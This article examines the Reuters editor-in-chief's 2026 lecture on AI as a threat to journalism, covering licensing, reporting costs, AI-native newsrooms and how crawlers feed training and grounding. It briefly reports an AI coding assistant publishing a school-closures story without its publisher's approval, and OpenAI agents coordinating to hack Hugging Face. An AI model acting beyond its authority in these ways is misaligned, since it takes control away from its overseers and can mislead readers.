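# The Reuters editor-in-chief's warning that AI is an existential threat to journalism

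## The lecture of July 2026 and what Galloni said

On 21 July 2026 Alessandra Galloni, editor-in-chief of Reuters, gave the Andrew Olle Media Lecture at the Sydney studios of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), the national public broadcaster. Reuters is a news agency, or wire service, that gathers news and sells it mainly to other media and to businesses. Galloni spoke about how journalism can stay relevant as more people get their news from artificial intelligence (AI), which she called a "potentially existential challenge" for news organisations. She said "our journalism should be licensed, not taken", and argued that AI companies should buy reporting under contract, as newspapers and broadcasters have long done.

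### The speaker and her hosts

Andrew Olle was an ABC broadcaster who died of an undiagnosed brain tumour in 1995, aged 47. His colleagues created the lecture in his memory, and the ticket money goes to the charity Brain Cancer Australia. Geraldine Doogue, a veteran Australian journalist, was the 2025 speaker, as Gosby reported in *Geraldine Doogue to deliver 2025 Andrew Olle Media Lecture* (2025). Galloni was the first speaker from a news agency in the lecture's thirty years.

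Galloni is Italian and has degrees from Harvard and the London School of Economics. According to radioinfo's *Alessandra Galloni to present the 2026 Andrew Olle Media Lecture* (2026), she started at Reuters in Rome in 1996, then spent 13 years at The Wall Street Journal, and returned to Reuters in 2013 to edit its Southern Europe bureau. The World Economic Forum's profile, *Alessandra Galloni*, adds that she became global news editor in January 2016. Reuters made her editor-in-chief in 2021, the first woman in the post. She had given a big public lecture before, in March 2022. *Full text of Alessandra Galloni's 2022 Reuters Memorial Lecture* (Galloni, 2022) begins with Russian military vehicles gathering north of Kyiv.

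After the Sydney lecture, the ABC presenter Hamish Macdonald led a panel with Galloni and four Australian media executives, but no one from an AI company. The executives were Hugh Marks, managing director of the ABC; Michael Miller, executive chairman of News Corp Australasia; Jane Palfreyman, managing director of SBS, the other public broadcaster; and Matt Stanton, chief executive of Nine Entertainment, which owns The Sydney Morning Herald and The Age.

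Miller went further than Galloni. He called the mining of his papers' content "theft" and suggested that it could become an existential threat to News Corp's business model, as Shilovsky reported in *Media companies advised to ink AI licensing deals* (2026). He argued that less revenue would mean fewer journalists at The Australian, the Herald Sun and The Daily Telegraph, and so less scrutiny of people in power. Mumbrella's *Newscorp's Michael Miller on 'the Big Steal'* carries an October 2025 speech in which he had already called AI an "existential issue". Stanton had also raised the subject earlier, telling shareholders that technology giants were "scraping and stealing" local content, as Lee reported in *Nine CEO warns AI threat is reaching 'D-Day' for Australian journalism* (2025).

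Timothy Koskie, who researches digital communication at the University of Sydney, wasn't sure that Miller's word, "theft", was right when Shilovsky asked him about it. But he was sure that AI companies were bypassing the consent of news organisations, including some that had offered to work with them. He said that nobody knows which companies do it most eagerly.

### How Reuters earns its living, and who protects it

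A newspaper sells its reports to readers or their attention to advertisers, while a news agency mostly sells to organisations that already have readers. radioinfo's *The further news travels from a human reporter* (2026) reproduces the full text of the lecture, in which Galloni listed Reuters' clients as broadcasters, newspapers and financial institutions. Reuters also runs a subscription website, but she said its journalism reaches billions of people a day largely through thousands of media clients. The agency invests in "the hardest, most expensive part of the work", which she called the origination, and licenses the result to its clients.

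Reuters has 2,600 journalists in 165 countries, by Galloni's count, and few newspapers could pay for even a small part of such a network. Thousands of clients can fund it together because they all receive the same dispatch, and each pays a fraction of what it would cost to send its own reporter. This works only as long as most of the people who want the dispatch can't get it for free, which is why an agency cares so much about the terms on which others may copy it.

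Agencies also sell material that others have gathered. In September, Ponsford (2026) reported in *Reuters replaces Getty as agency partner for 70-year ITN news archive* that Reuters had taken over from Getty in selling access to seventy years of footage belonging to ITN, the British television news company.

Galloni traced Reuters back to Paul Julius Reuter, who founded it in London in 1851. He had earlier used 45 pigeons to carry stock market prices between Aachen and Brussels, across a gap in the telegraph line, and they beat the mail train by hours. Her favourite story is from 1865. Reuter had paid for a private telegraph extension to Crookhaven, on the south-western tip of Ireland. When a steamer approached with news that Abraham Lincoln had been shot, Reuter's men rowed out, collected the dispatch and wired it on, and London's papers had the news before the ship docked. In her telling,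 Reuter understood the value of trusted news, of getting it first, and of owning the means to deliver it.

By Galloni's account, the company's legal protections date from the Second World War. In 1941 the British government pressed Reuters to serve the national interest with what she called "essentially propaganda". She said the owners refused, sold the company to a broader group of newspaper proprietors, and wrote the Trust Principles, which commit the agency to integrity, independence and freedom from bias. An independent body, the Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company, enforces the principles. It holds a single "Founders Share" in Thomson Reuters, the parent company, which allows it to outvote all the other shareholders combined.

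Australians have had a large part in this. The Australian Associated Press (AAP), the national news agency, co-owned Reuters from 1947 to 2020. Kim Williams, the ABC's chairman and in a sense Galloni's host, chaired the Founders Share Company for eight years, until December 2025. Mediaweek's *Reuters editor-in-chief Alessandra Galloni to deliver 2026 Andrew Olle Media Lecture* (2026) noted the coincidence that the ABC had just hired Galloni's deputy, Simon Robinson, as its director of news.

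Galloni said that Reuters follows the Trust Principles in its dealings with AI companies, as it does with governments, broadcasters and banks, and that AI companies should value an association with this kind of news. That may be true, but most of her argument about AI concerns money, and the Founders Share brings in none. It protects against an owner or government that wants to distort the reporting.

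### The argument in five steps

A language model is an AI system that produces text, and chatbots are built on such models. Training sets the model's internal numbers by having it predict large amounts of text, which may include news reports. Grounding happens after training, when a user asks a question and the system fetches documents for the model to answer from. A licensing deal is a contract that lets an AI company use a publisher's content in return for payment, on stated conditions.

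On 3 July, Microsoft (2026) announced a licensing agreement that allows its assistant, Copilot, to use the text of Nine's mastheads, including paywalled text, to ground its answers. Copilot displays headlines, snippets and summaries, cites the source, and directs users to Nine's sites for the full story.

Galloni did not number her points, and she spread them across a long speech with a good deal of history and war reporting in between. Put end to end, they run like this:

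1. AI companies take reporting, largely without consent or payment. They "expropriate the content we have worked hard to gather" and train their models on it.
2. Money and audiences move to them as a result. Revenue that should go to newsrooms, and the audiences that newsrooms have built, go to technology giants instead. Galloni cited the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, an international survey, for the finding that 10 percent of news consumers now get news from AI chatbots, nearly half as many again as a year earlier. Among people under 35 it is 16 percent. She thought both figures too low, since they leave out the AI summaries that Google shows with its search results.
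3. Original reporting, meaning news that a journalist gathers first-hand, is costly, and AI can't do most of it. Her examples were a photographer under fire in a Gaza hospital, a correspondent with rape survivors in a refugee camp on the border of Chad and Sudan, and a reporter coaxing evidence of corporate misconduct out of a reluctant source.
4. AI companies need this reporting. By their own admission, she said, it is "disproportionately valuable for training and grounding their models". She added survey figures suggesting that people trust news less the further it travels from a human reporter.
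5. So news organisations should sell it to them, provided the buyers properly represent it, properly attribute it and properly pay for it.

Galloni presented the first two steps as the industry's fears, saying "the fear is" that companies will go on doing this. But by the end of the same passage she called it "a plunder", so it seems fair to treat the claims as hers. She borrowed some of the alarm from A. G. Sulzberger, publisher of The New York Times, whose call for publishers to fight AI companies is the subject of the Reuters Institute's *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how)* (2026). She gave no figure for the money that has moved.

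Most of the difficulty lies between the fourth step and the fifth. Even if AI companies need original reporting, it doesn't follow that they will pay for it, because they may be able to take it for free. For them to pay, something has to make the free copy unavailable or unattractive: a court ruling, a statute, a technical barrier, or a paid feed so much faster and cleaner than the public web that it is worth the price.

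Galloni knew that much of this was unresolved. She mentioned the lawsuits and cited Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's promise of legislation. He made that promise in his 15 July speech, which prompted the University of Sydney's *Experts respond to PM's 'AI in Australia's interest' address* (2026). She concluded only that there is "no principled reason" why Reuters cannot sell its reporting to AI companies. That may address a seller's doubts, but it doesn't give AI companies a reason to pay.

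Her evidence that AI companies need news is also weaker than it sounds. She named only OpenAI, which she said had described training as impossible without copyrighted materials "in general". That remark supports the view that models depend on text other people own, which few would dispute, but it also covers novels, textbooks and song lyrics. It isn't specific to news, let alone news from an agency.

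Only one of the three conditions of sale is about money. Proper representation means that a client may not alter the editorial meaning of a report, and that Reuters can demand a correction if it does. Proper attribution means credit. Reuters asks the same of its other clients, and both conditions are simple enough to check when a newspaper prints an agency story as it stands. They are harder to check with a chatbot, which rewords nearly everything. Grounding at least leaves a particular document to cite and to compare with the answer. Training mixes a report into billions of other sentences, and it is hard to see what attribution could mean there. Galloni applied her conditions to licensing deals as a whole and did not distinguish between grounding and training.

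### Reuters as a seller

Reuters already sells news to AI companies, and it gains if more of them have to pay. Galloni said Reuters had signed such deals, and near the end of the lecture she spoke of what news organisations owe to "the AI companies that are now paying us for our content". She also said long experience of licensing had given Reuters a good understanding of what its work is worth. She did not name any AI customers or prices in the lecture.

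This commercial interest gives her a reason to stress how much buyers need the product, but it doesn't make her wrong, and a seller with thousands of contracts probably knows the market better than most. It also puts her in a different position from the executives who shared the stage with her. When a chatbot answers a question that would once have sent someone to a newspaper's website, the newspaper loses a visit. A news agency has far fewer visits to lose and can treat the chatbot's maker as another client with an audience. Reuters is still threatened indirectly, because its clients include those newspapers, and a newspaper with less income has less to spend on wire copy. Clients also publish Reuters reports on their own sites, so an AI company that copies those sites may get the agency's work without dealing with the agency.

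### The seatbelt

Galloni ended by suggesting that newsrooms share what they are learning about AI, as Volvo shared the three-point seatbelt. A Volvo engineer invented the belt in 1959, and the company let other carmakers use it for free. Newsrooms, she suggested, could explain how they caught an AI-generated fake before it aired, noticed a synthetic voice on a source's phone call, or spotted a campaign to plant a false story in a search index. They could also share what their governance committees find out about which tasks AI can and can't yet do reliably.

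The Volvo comparison is slightly odd in a lecture about getting paid for intellectual property, since Volvo gave its intellectual property away. But Volvo still charged for its cars, and Galloni wasn't offering to give away the reporting. Her closer parallel was war coverage. When reporters from rival organisations are in the same street in Kyiv or Khartoum, their security teams swap information about threats, safe corridors and medical evacuation, because nobody thinks it is fair to compete over a colleague's life. It is less clear whether newsrooms would be as willing to share details of an embarrassing AI error. Galloni proposed no forum or timetable for the sharing.

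### How the press reported it

The word "existential" made the headlines, though its use changed slightly as others repeated it. It appears once in the printed text, at the end of the opening passage. Galloni said that after two decades of losing advertising to social media, of misinformation and of audiences avoiding the news, "we now face a new, potentially existential challenge". She gave no date or probability for it.

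Three days later, Katz (2026) wrote in *Reuters Editor Warns AI Poses 'Existential' Threat to Journalism*, on the American entertainment site TheWrap, that AI could pose such a threat if publishers aren't fairly compensated. The condition is Katz's paraphrase, and it joins the warning to a demand for fair payment that Galloni made much later in the speech, as one of her terms for selling news. The summary is reasonable but stronger than what she said, because it implies that fair payment would remove the danger. Galloni said that news organisations should insist on payment, but she never said that it would be enough.

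AAP's report, *AI an existential challenge for news, media chief warns* (Farid, 2026), kept Galloni's phrase "potentially existential challenge" intact. Farid also wrote that she had advocated an "adapt-or-perish approach", a phrase that does not appear in the printed lecture. One of his quotations differs from the printed text by a few words, so she may have departed from her script in places.

Other outlets emphasised different parts of the lecture. In the United States, Roush (2026), in *How Reuters is using AI to help its reporting*, left out the warning and excerpted Galloni's account of the AI tools in Reuters' newsroom. The News Media Coalition, a trade body for publishers and agencies, thought that most coverage had focused on licensing, trust and AI governance and had missed the most important passage. Its *Primary source, on the ground* (2026) identifies that passage as the one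 where Galloni says that her journalists have the training, judgement and access to report what is happening. Much of the lecture was about access and governments that withdraw it. Galloni cited the White House's removal of the Associated Press from official briefings and the Pentagon's restrictions on reporters. "Training and judgement are ours to provide. Access is not," said Andrew Moger, the coalition's chief executive, in its *Reuters Editor-in-Chief echoes NMC on primary source journalism*.

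The coalition was promoting its own list of principles for newsgathering at the time, and it emphasized that Galloni had reached similar views independently. The agreement is not very surprising, because Reuters is a founding member of the coalition and supported the drafting of the list.

On the day of the lecture, Nine cut 30 jobs in its publishing and print divisions, less than three weeks after the Microsoft deal. The Australian media podcast Fourth Estate responded by asking why newsrooms are still shrinking if AI brings publishers new revenue. A deal that new could hardly have changed Nine's staffing plans, so the cuts don't show that licensing fails. But Galloni's argument for original reporting has a gap, because it depends on licensing money reaching reporters, and the fees go to the company that owns the newspaper.

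## What original reporting costs and how much of it AI can do

Galloni said original reporting is costly "in money and human terms" and that AI can't do most of it. Her case for licensing depends on both claims. If AI could do the reporting, AI companies would have little reason to buy it from Reuters. If reporting were cheap, copying it would matter much less.

### What Reuters spends

Reuters has 70 people covering the war in Ukraine, working on both sides. They include technicians and safety advisers as well as writers, photographers and video journalists. Reuters stayed in Moscow when other news organisations left.

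According to radioinfo's text of the speech, an armoured vehicle costs $250,000, and a generator for Kyiv or Baghdad costs $50,000. Ballistic vests and other safety gear cost $1 million a year. Reuters rented passenger planes for hundreds of thousands of dollars to get more than 100 staff and family members out of Kabul. It also pays for insurance for reporters in war zones, though Galloni gave no figure.

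Four of her colleagues have died covering conflicts in the past five years. By her account, the Taliban killed Danish Siddiqui in Afghanistan, Israeli strikes killed Issam Abdallah in southern Lebanon and Hussam al-Masri at Nasser hospital in Gaza, and a Russian air strike killed Ryan Evans in Kramatorsk, eastern Ukraine. She said she had repeatedly asked for explanations and received none.

The dollar figures are probably a small part of the total cost, though Galloni didn't say what the whole newsroom costs. If each of the agency's 2,600 journalists cost $100,000 a year in pay and overheads, which is only an assumption, the total would be $260 million, and the safety gear would be less than half a percent of it. The main expense of reporting is people's time, including the weeks they spend on leads that go nowhere, so it matters a good deal how much of that time AI can save.

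### The first copy and all the others

Nearly all of this money goes into producing the first copy of a story. Once a photographer has sent a picture from Gaza, passing it on to one more client costs Reuters almost nothing.

If an investigation costs $500,000 and delivering it costs a few cents per client, Reuters breaks even by charging 2,000 clients about $250 each, or 20 clients about $25,000 each. In general, the break-even price per client is F/n + c, where F is the cost of producing the first copy, n is the number of paying clients and c is the cost of delivery to each client.

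Someone who copies the story from a client's website pays c but not F, so they can always sell it for less or give it away. Some clients may then stop paying, which lowers n and raises the price for the remaining clients, so more of them leave. If this goes on long enough, nobody pays F or does the reporting. The copiers lose too, because they have nothing left to copy. But one copier who held back wouldn't save the agency, since the others would carry on.

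Newspapers have always rewritten each other's stories, but a person had to do the rewriting. *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) reports that putting a regional story into the BBC's house style can take about 30 minutes, and that the broadcaster has built an AI tool, Style Assist, to cut that time substantially. Anyone with a similar tool can rewrite another outlet's story just as quickly. AI has therefore made a rewritten copy almost as cheap to produce as a verbatim one. It may also make original reporting cheaper, depending on which parts of a reporter's work it can do.

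### From the first lead to the last translation

Galloni thinks AI tools are "great at finding news", and her best examples involve large sets of documents. For "The Revenge of Donald Trump", a 2025 series that documented at least 470 targets of the president's retribution, reporters used AI to build databases of thousands of media posts. They also used it to search Trump's speeches and orders and his top appointees' writings for evidence of political motives.

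In another investigation that year, a Reuters team working in Damascus, Beirut, Cairo, London and Toronto had photographs of 20,000 pages of documents from the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria. AI tools turned the photographs into searchable text, which helped the team reveal a mass grave and the men behind it. Someone still had to reach the papers and photograph them first.

AI is used more extensively in data journalism than in most other kinds of reporting. In *From prompts to loops* (2026), the data journalist Jacopo Ottaviani wrote that he now uses it at every stage of his projects and feels more like a conductor than a builder.

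AI can't replace a witness at a hospital under fire, but a lot of news happens in front of a microphone, and AI can help report it. Nicholas De Leon, a senior reporter at Consumer Reports, runs a local site called Tucson Daily Brief in his spare time. His software turns the streamed audio of a town meeting into a transcript and drafts a report from it. He then checks the draft against the transcript, edits it and approves it. This account comes from The Sam Ellis Show's *The Newsroom They're Trying to Build* (2026), written by an AI journalist that works under human editorial review and corresponded with De Leon by email.

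De Leon himself estimates that the drafts are about 90 percent ready to publish, according to *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The transcription software can mangle Spanish-language names, a serious flaw in Tucson. Still, nobody else had written up some of these meetings, so reports on them can fairly be called original, even though software did much of the work.

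Persuading people to talk is harder. De Leon himself asked the town of Oro Valley, north of Tucson, the developer and Costco whether the retailer was coming there. On The Raytrace, a video-game news site he also runs, he let software decide whether to email companies with questions. It sent two requests about the same story to a games company's merchandise help desk, and a third about a story he had already dropped. He has since added checks for a press address and for any request still open.

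An engineer can fix mistakes like these, and software may soon handle most routine requests for comment. But Galloni's reluctant source with evidence of corporate misconduct risks losing a job or being sued, and needs to judge whether the person asking will keep a promise.

AI can do part of the verification by quickly comparing a sentence with a document, but the document may be wrong. In November the Croatian local news site Moj Kraj published an obituary of a film educator with the wrong day of death. The software found support for Friday in one source but did not detect that another had Saturday. The publisher, Tihomir Jauk, corrected the day after the Croatian Film Association got in touch. A reporter might have made the same mistake, but one who saw the conflict could have phoned the association before publication.

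AI does the most in writing, translating and distributing news. Reuters' tool Factgenie produces headlines from a press release in seconds. Its journalists can also draft the urgent first paragraph of a breaking story in under a minute and have half a dozen translations moments later. A second tool, Lynx Insight, analyses financial data in real time, and Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi found that Reuters can publish some financial alerts within six to eight seconds. Le Monde has put its translation style book into ChatGPT models, which has given its journalists more time for reporting and analysis, according to *How news organizations are using AI* by OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT.

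If original reporting means news that a journalist gathers first-hand, the claim that AI can't do most of it is close to true by definition and doesn't tell us much. A more useful question is how much of what Reuters sells is original reporting in this sense. Galloni described agencies as dispatching millions of items of information every day, and many of these must be prices, earnings and official statements. AI can probably do a large share of the work if we count items, but much less if we count the money and danger involved.

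Galloni also chose examples of reporting that is especially hard for AI. A photographer in Gaza shows that AI can't do some reporting, which nobody disputes, but her claim about "most" reporting depends on the whole range. Some of that range looks easier to replace. If Factgenie can read a press release in seconds, a bank could use its own model to read the same release and skip the agency. Reuters could still sell its speed, its checks and its name, and those may be enough, but Galloni didn't discuss whether customers might bypass it this way.

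### Who checks the software

Reuters recently tested an outside company's tool for adding keywords to pictures. It labelled a SpaceX spaceship as a missile, and staff caught the error. The mistake understandably worried Galloni. An agency's errors spread as easily as its reports, and thousands of clients might have received the mislabelled picture. She added that AI in other newsrooms had invented headlines and reported the deaths of living people. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of such cases in the British trade publication Press Gazette, with entries from the Mississippi Free Press to The New York Times.

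Reuters has three rules for using AI. Its journalists are responsible for everything they publish, whatever tools they use. It tells readers when AI has played a "foundational or defining role" in a piece. It corrects errors quickly and openly, as it did before AI.

The rules have three levels of oversight. Reporters, editors and the people who build the tools are accountable for them day to day. A review committee tracks and evaluates experimental tools. Above it, an AI governance committee led by Galloni decides whether a tool meets the agency's standards, and can pause, change or scrap it.

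The Reuters editor-in-chief said a human checks everything the agency publishes, both for factual errors and for news that AI will probably miss. For example, a central banker known for favouring low interest rates might suddenly talk like someone who wants to raise them, and that change would be the story.

It isn't obvious how this rule fits with an alert that goes out in six to eight seconds. A person can check one earnings figure against a press release in that time, but can't think very hard about what it means. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi suggest that Reuters may be able to manage the risk because traders notice a wrong number almost at once. An error in a political story or an investigation may stay hidden for months.

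Other news organisations also rely on human checks, and some are finding this difficult. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, published in August, draws on interviews with 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries. The institute is a research centre at Oxford University, separate from the news agency. Some of the newsrooms had no formal policy, and journalists simply used tools such as ChatGPT. Others had written guidelines, a committee drawn from several departments, and someone to review AI output. A few large broadcasters, including the BBC and Czech Television, had appointed specialists in responsible AI.

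Galloni's description places Reuters somewhere between the last two groups. It has principles, committees and human review, and the editor-in-chief, rather than a specialist with less authority, makes the final decision.

But Sannuta Raghu, head of AI product at the Indian news site Scroll, said that reviewing everything so closely was causing fatigue, and Scroll now limits how much AI-assisted work its staff are expected to review. People also tend to believe fluent AI answers. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the University of Pennsylvania, ran three studies with 1,372 participants, who adopted AI answers even when the researchers had deliberately made them wrong.

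Even an alert reviewer will also miss some errors when reading one item at a time. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, gave the example of a translation tool that uses male pronouns too often, which nobody can see in one text but which shows up across 10,000. Galloni said that a committee evaluates experimental tools, but she didn't describe checking for such patterns across the output of tools in daily use.

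In *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026) asked organisations how much the checking costs. He directs a media research centre in Bergen and disclosed that two of those organisations help fund it. At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day, and a second model checks these suggestions before any journalist sees them. In October, the second model rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system.

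The regional daily Bergens Tidende doesn't let AI write its stories, but uses it to write short versions of finished ones. Nobody has timed the work, but the paper's development editor, Jan Stian Vold, estimates that the reporter needs between a few seconds and two minutes to check the AI's version, and an editor another minute or two. Writing one by hand takes an estimated three to five minutes. Vold guesses that one in ten of the AI versions needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missed point.

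The check is quick because the reporter already knows the story. An editor who gets a machine's draft about a meeting that no colleague attended first has to find out what happened. Bergens Tidende publishes at most 20 of its own stories a day, so even if the checks took no time, the tool would save reporters at most 100 minutes a day in total. That time is welcome, but it isn't enough for many investigations.

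### Newsrooms with almost nobody in them

The best evidence against Galloni's view comes from outlets built around AI from the start. The database Jindex.ai lists about 30 of them worldwide. Kahn (2026) interviewed the people behind five of them for *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, which the Reuters Institute first published in October. These outlets use AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks without a person directing each one.

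One of the five, RuntimeWire, has beaten much larger rivals to a big story. The technologist Ryan Merket founded the American site in May. At Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, OpenAI revealed how its own agents had communicated with one another to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. RuntimeWire had nobody at the conference but published the news three hours before Wired.

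Merket had seen a photograph that OpenAI's president posted on X, showing a QR code that led to the live captions. As he explained in Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?*, he captured a transcript and fed it into his system, which researched, drafted, edited and fact-checked the story. The first version appeared about six minutes later.

This is impressive, and any technology reporter should find it uncomfortable. But a human, Merket, spotted the code and decided that the disclosure was news. RuntimeWire got the news out sooner, but the public would have had it that afternoon because OpenAI's staff were telling a roomful of people what had happened. There would have been no captions to read if OpenAI had wanted to keep the matter quiet.

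The economics are more worrying for Reuters. Merket runs the system for roughly $100 a day, according to Forward Future's *What if agentic AI is better at the news than humans*, so the price of one armoured vehicle would fund it for almost seven years. The $100 excludes his own labour, which he puts at 14 to 16 hours a day. The site has published nearly 2,000 articles, many without any human intervention, which is hard to reconcile with the assurance on its ethics page that the process "starts and ends with people". Gizmodo found the writing flat and lacking the depth that many human newsrooms provide.

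Redazione Zero, in Italy, has gone further. Its publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules but approves nothing before publication. Each morning two agents, one using Anthropic's models and one using OpenAI's, gather news separately. The system then selects and writes the stories according to a public charter. Other AI programs check the stories and can block publication, and another writes an editorial about the day's choices. Readers can challenge an article and get an answer within 48 hours, and Salmeri decides on corrections himself. There have been four corrections, one of them because the system had misinterpreted a fact-check.

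The four corrections may understate the number of errors, because a count of corrections depends partly on how many readers notice a mistake and complain. Abu-Fadel, whose article was itself drafted with AI, points out that Kahn did not independently audit the outlets' accuracy. Salmeri's charter also bans crime and court reporting and restricts health coverage. These limits are sensible because a mistake in those fields can ruin somebody's life, but they remove a good part of what a general newspaper does.

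At the other outlets, people keep more control over what appears. Moj Kraj follows more than 2,000 sources across 124 Croatian localities, and its software produces about 100 drafts a day. Only 20 to 30 score high enough on neutrality and other measures to qualify for publication. In Montreal, Journal Métro's only employee, editor-in-chief Olivier Robichaud, verifies every draft. Tucson Daily Brief publishes routine roundups automatically, and no one reads the assembled morning brief before it goes out.

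An AI coding assistant once published a feature on proposed school closures without De Leon's specific approval. The feature listed a school that the district had already taken off the list. The Sam Ellis Show reported that he withdrew the story and put a new version at the same address, with no note about the old one. Reuters' third rule would have required him to correct the error openly.

Much of what these outlets publish comes from official sources or from journalism that somebody else paid for. They depend on other newsrooms when they summarise reporting, and would run short of material if every newsroom did the same, but they can cover meeting recordings, permits and official notices on their own. A town that has lost its newspaper could gain real coverage for very little money. Galloni's claim holds up well for news that somebody wants to hide or that happens where nobody is recording,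 but it is much weaker for the public record, which many junior reporters used to cover. Either way, these outlets may not make money, since Tucson Daily Brief doesn't yet make a profit.

### Jobs

Larger publishers are now trying the same methods. Aspen Digital describes a test at Mediahuis, a Belgian newspaper group, in which one AI agent may scan feeds from parliament, another drafts the copy, and others check the facts and review it for legal problems. A human editor makes the final decision, but no reporter works on the story. Mediahuis wants its reporters to concentrate on investigations and other "signature journalism".

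That plan is attractive if the reporters stay. But young reporters also get to know a parliament and the people in it by covering routine stories, and some of those people later become sources. It may be hard to automate these stories without weakening the rest of the beat.

A French journalists' union has condemned 400 job cuts at EBRA, a regional newspaper group. The union thinks the cuts will deepen readers' distrust. The October media roundup in *Inside the Rise of "AI-Native" Newsrooms Run by Autonomous Agents* (White, 2026) includes a franceinfo headline that described them as "in favour of AI". The link to AI is much more direct here than in Nine's 30 job cuts in July, although the description comes from a dispute in which the union is one side. A publisher short of money may cut jobs first and hope that software will do the work.

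When nearly 500 British journalists went on strike at The Guardian in December 2024, their union accused management of using ChatGPT and Claude to suggest headlines and describe pictures. Management disputes the details.

Publishers usually say that AI frees reporters for better work. In a survey of 448 newsrooms by FT Strategies and WAN-IFRA, cited by the Reuters Institute, the most common measure of success with AI was efficiency, and 42 percent reported saving time. That figure would be the same whether newsrooms used the time for more reporting, such as another call to a source, or employed fewer people.

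AI can also put a reporter out of work without doing any of her job, if readers get their news from a chatbot and her newspaper loses the income. Galloni's warning is mostly about this kind of job loss. Her remedy, licensing fees, could replace some of the lost income, but it gives a publisher no reason to rehire someone whose work a machine now does for less.

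## How AI companies obtain and use news reports

On 3 June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a British regulator, ordered Google to let websites keep their content out of its AI answers. Reuters' report on the decision, *Google must let UK publishers opt out of AI search* (2026), appeared shortly after 9 p.m. London time that day on the website of ARY News, a Pakistani broadcaster that is presumably a Reuters client. Anyone can copy the text from there without visiting Reuters.

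An AI company can use that copy to train a model or as a source for the model's answers. The two uses require different text, and a publisher can refuse each in a different way.

### How a report ends up in a model

The copying starts with a crawler, a program that automatically visits web pages and copies their contents. A compliant crawler first reads the site's robots.txt, a file in which the owner lists what crawlers may visit. Following the file is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. ARY's robots.txt applies to the story on ARY's site, and Reuters's own file has no effect there. ARY's page carries a tag that lets search engines index the story and show an excerpt of any length.

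An AI company may not need its own crawler. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, archives billions of web pages and gives the copies away, and many developers have trained models on them. A publisher can block Common Crawl, but developers keep the copies they have already downloaded.

Software then cleans the collected pages by stripping out material around the story, such as the prayer times, gold rates and video links on ARY's page. It may also strip out the Reuters byline. The software discards pages that look like spam and removes duplicates. If 300 sites publish the same dispatch, it may keep a single copy, which could come from any of them. Several near-copies often remain, however, because clients change headlines and cut final paragraphs.

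The training software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce

−Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token that actually appears at position t. The sum shrinks as the model gives more probability to the words the journalist really wrote. One report changes these numbers by tiny amounts, and millions of other documents change the same numbers. Most of what remains is statistical: how a court story usually opens, which words tend to follow "Competition and Markets", which facts turned up in many places.

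A language model sometimes retains a whole passage from its training data, which researchers call memorisation. If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, its chance of producing the passage word for word is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. At 0.99 per token, the chance is about 60 percent. A fairly small improvement in prediction can therefore turn a model that paraphrases a passage into one that reproduces it exactly.

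Nicholas Carlini and colleagues measured how often language models repeat their training data word for word in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). They gave models the openings of passages from the training data and checked whether the continuations matched the originals exactly. Matches were more common in larger models, with longer openings, and for passages that appeared many times in the data. OpenAI made a similar point about news in *OpenAI and journalism* (2024), its public answer to a lawsuit by The New York Times, where it called memorisation a rare failure that is more common when text appears on many websites. It said the Times articles its models had repeated seemed to be years old and to have spread across other sites.

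This is awkward for Reuters, whose business depends on having the same text published in many places. Removing duplicates reduces the risk, but only for copies the software detects.

### How a report ends up in an answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, a day after the CMA's decision, whether British newspapers can now opt out of Google's AI answers. A model that finished training in the spring has no information about the decision, so the system turns the question into a search, retrieves a few pages, perhaps including ARY's, and adds their text to the model's input. The model writes an answer from that text, usually in new words, and the system attaches links. This process does not change the model's internal numbers.

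*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) distinguishes between crawlers that collect training data, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, those that index pages for AI search, such as OAI-SearchBot, and those that fetch a page in response to a user's question, such as ChatGPT-User. A site can set a separate rule for each. But if it allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for training and search, according to the advertising trade site PPC Land (2026).

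If the chatbot retrieved ARY's copy of the Reuters report, the link leads to ARY. That seems fair to ARY, which presumably paid for the story, but Reuters doesn't get the visit, and it gets credit only if the answer mentions it. If Reuters later corrects the report and ARY doesn't, the chatbot may keep repeating the mistake. Galloni's condition is that clients must correct errors, but Reuters can't easily enforce it against an AI company that never became a client.

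The same report can also have a different value for training than for grounding. For training, a report from 2019 may be as useful as one from this morning, and a developer that already has a large archive can do without the next article. Grounding requires current text, which may lose most of its value within days, so a publisher has new material to sell each day. The law may also treat the two uses differently, because training makes copies that no reader sees, while a grounded answer can show the public part of a report.

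Demand seems to be moving towards grounding. TollBit, a company that helps publishers monitor and charge AI crawlers, reported in *State of the Bots* (2025) that retrieval for answers had overtaken training on its network by early 2025. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* gives later TollBit figures. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, training crawls fell about 15 percent, while retrieval rose about 33 percent and indexing for AI search about 59 percent.

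By contrast, training made up nearly 80 percent of AI crawling across Cloudflare's network in mid-2025, according to the company's *The crawl-to-click gap*. Cloudflare handles traffic for more than a fifth of web domains. The two companies monitor different websites, which probably explains much of the difference. People ask chatbots about the news more often than about a furniture shop. On news sites alone, Cloudflare found that ChatGPT-User made 14.9 percent of AI crawler requests, compared with 17.4 percent for GPTBot.

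### Who blocks the crawlers

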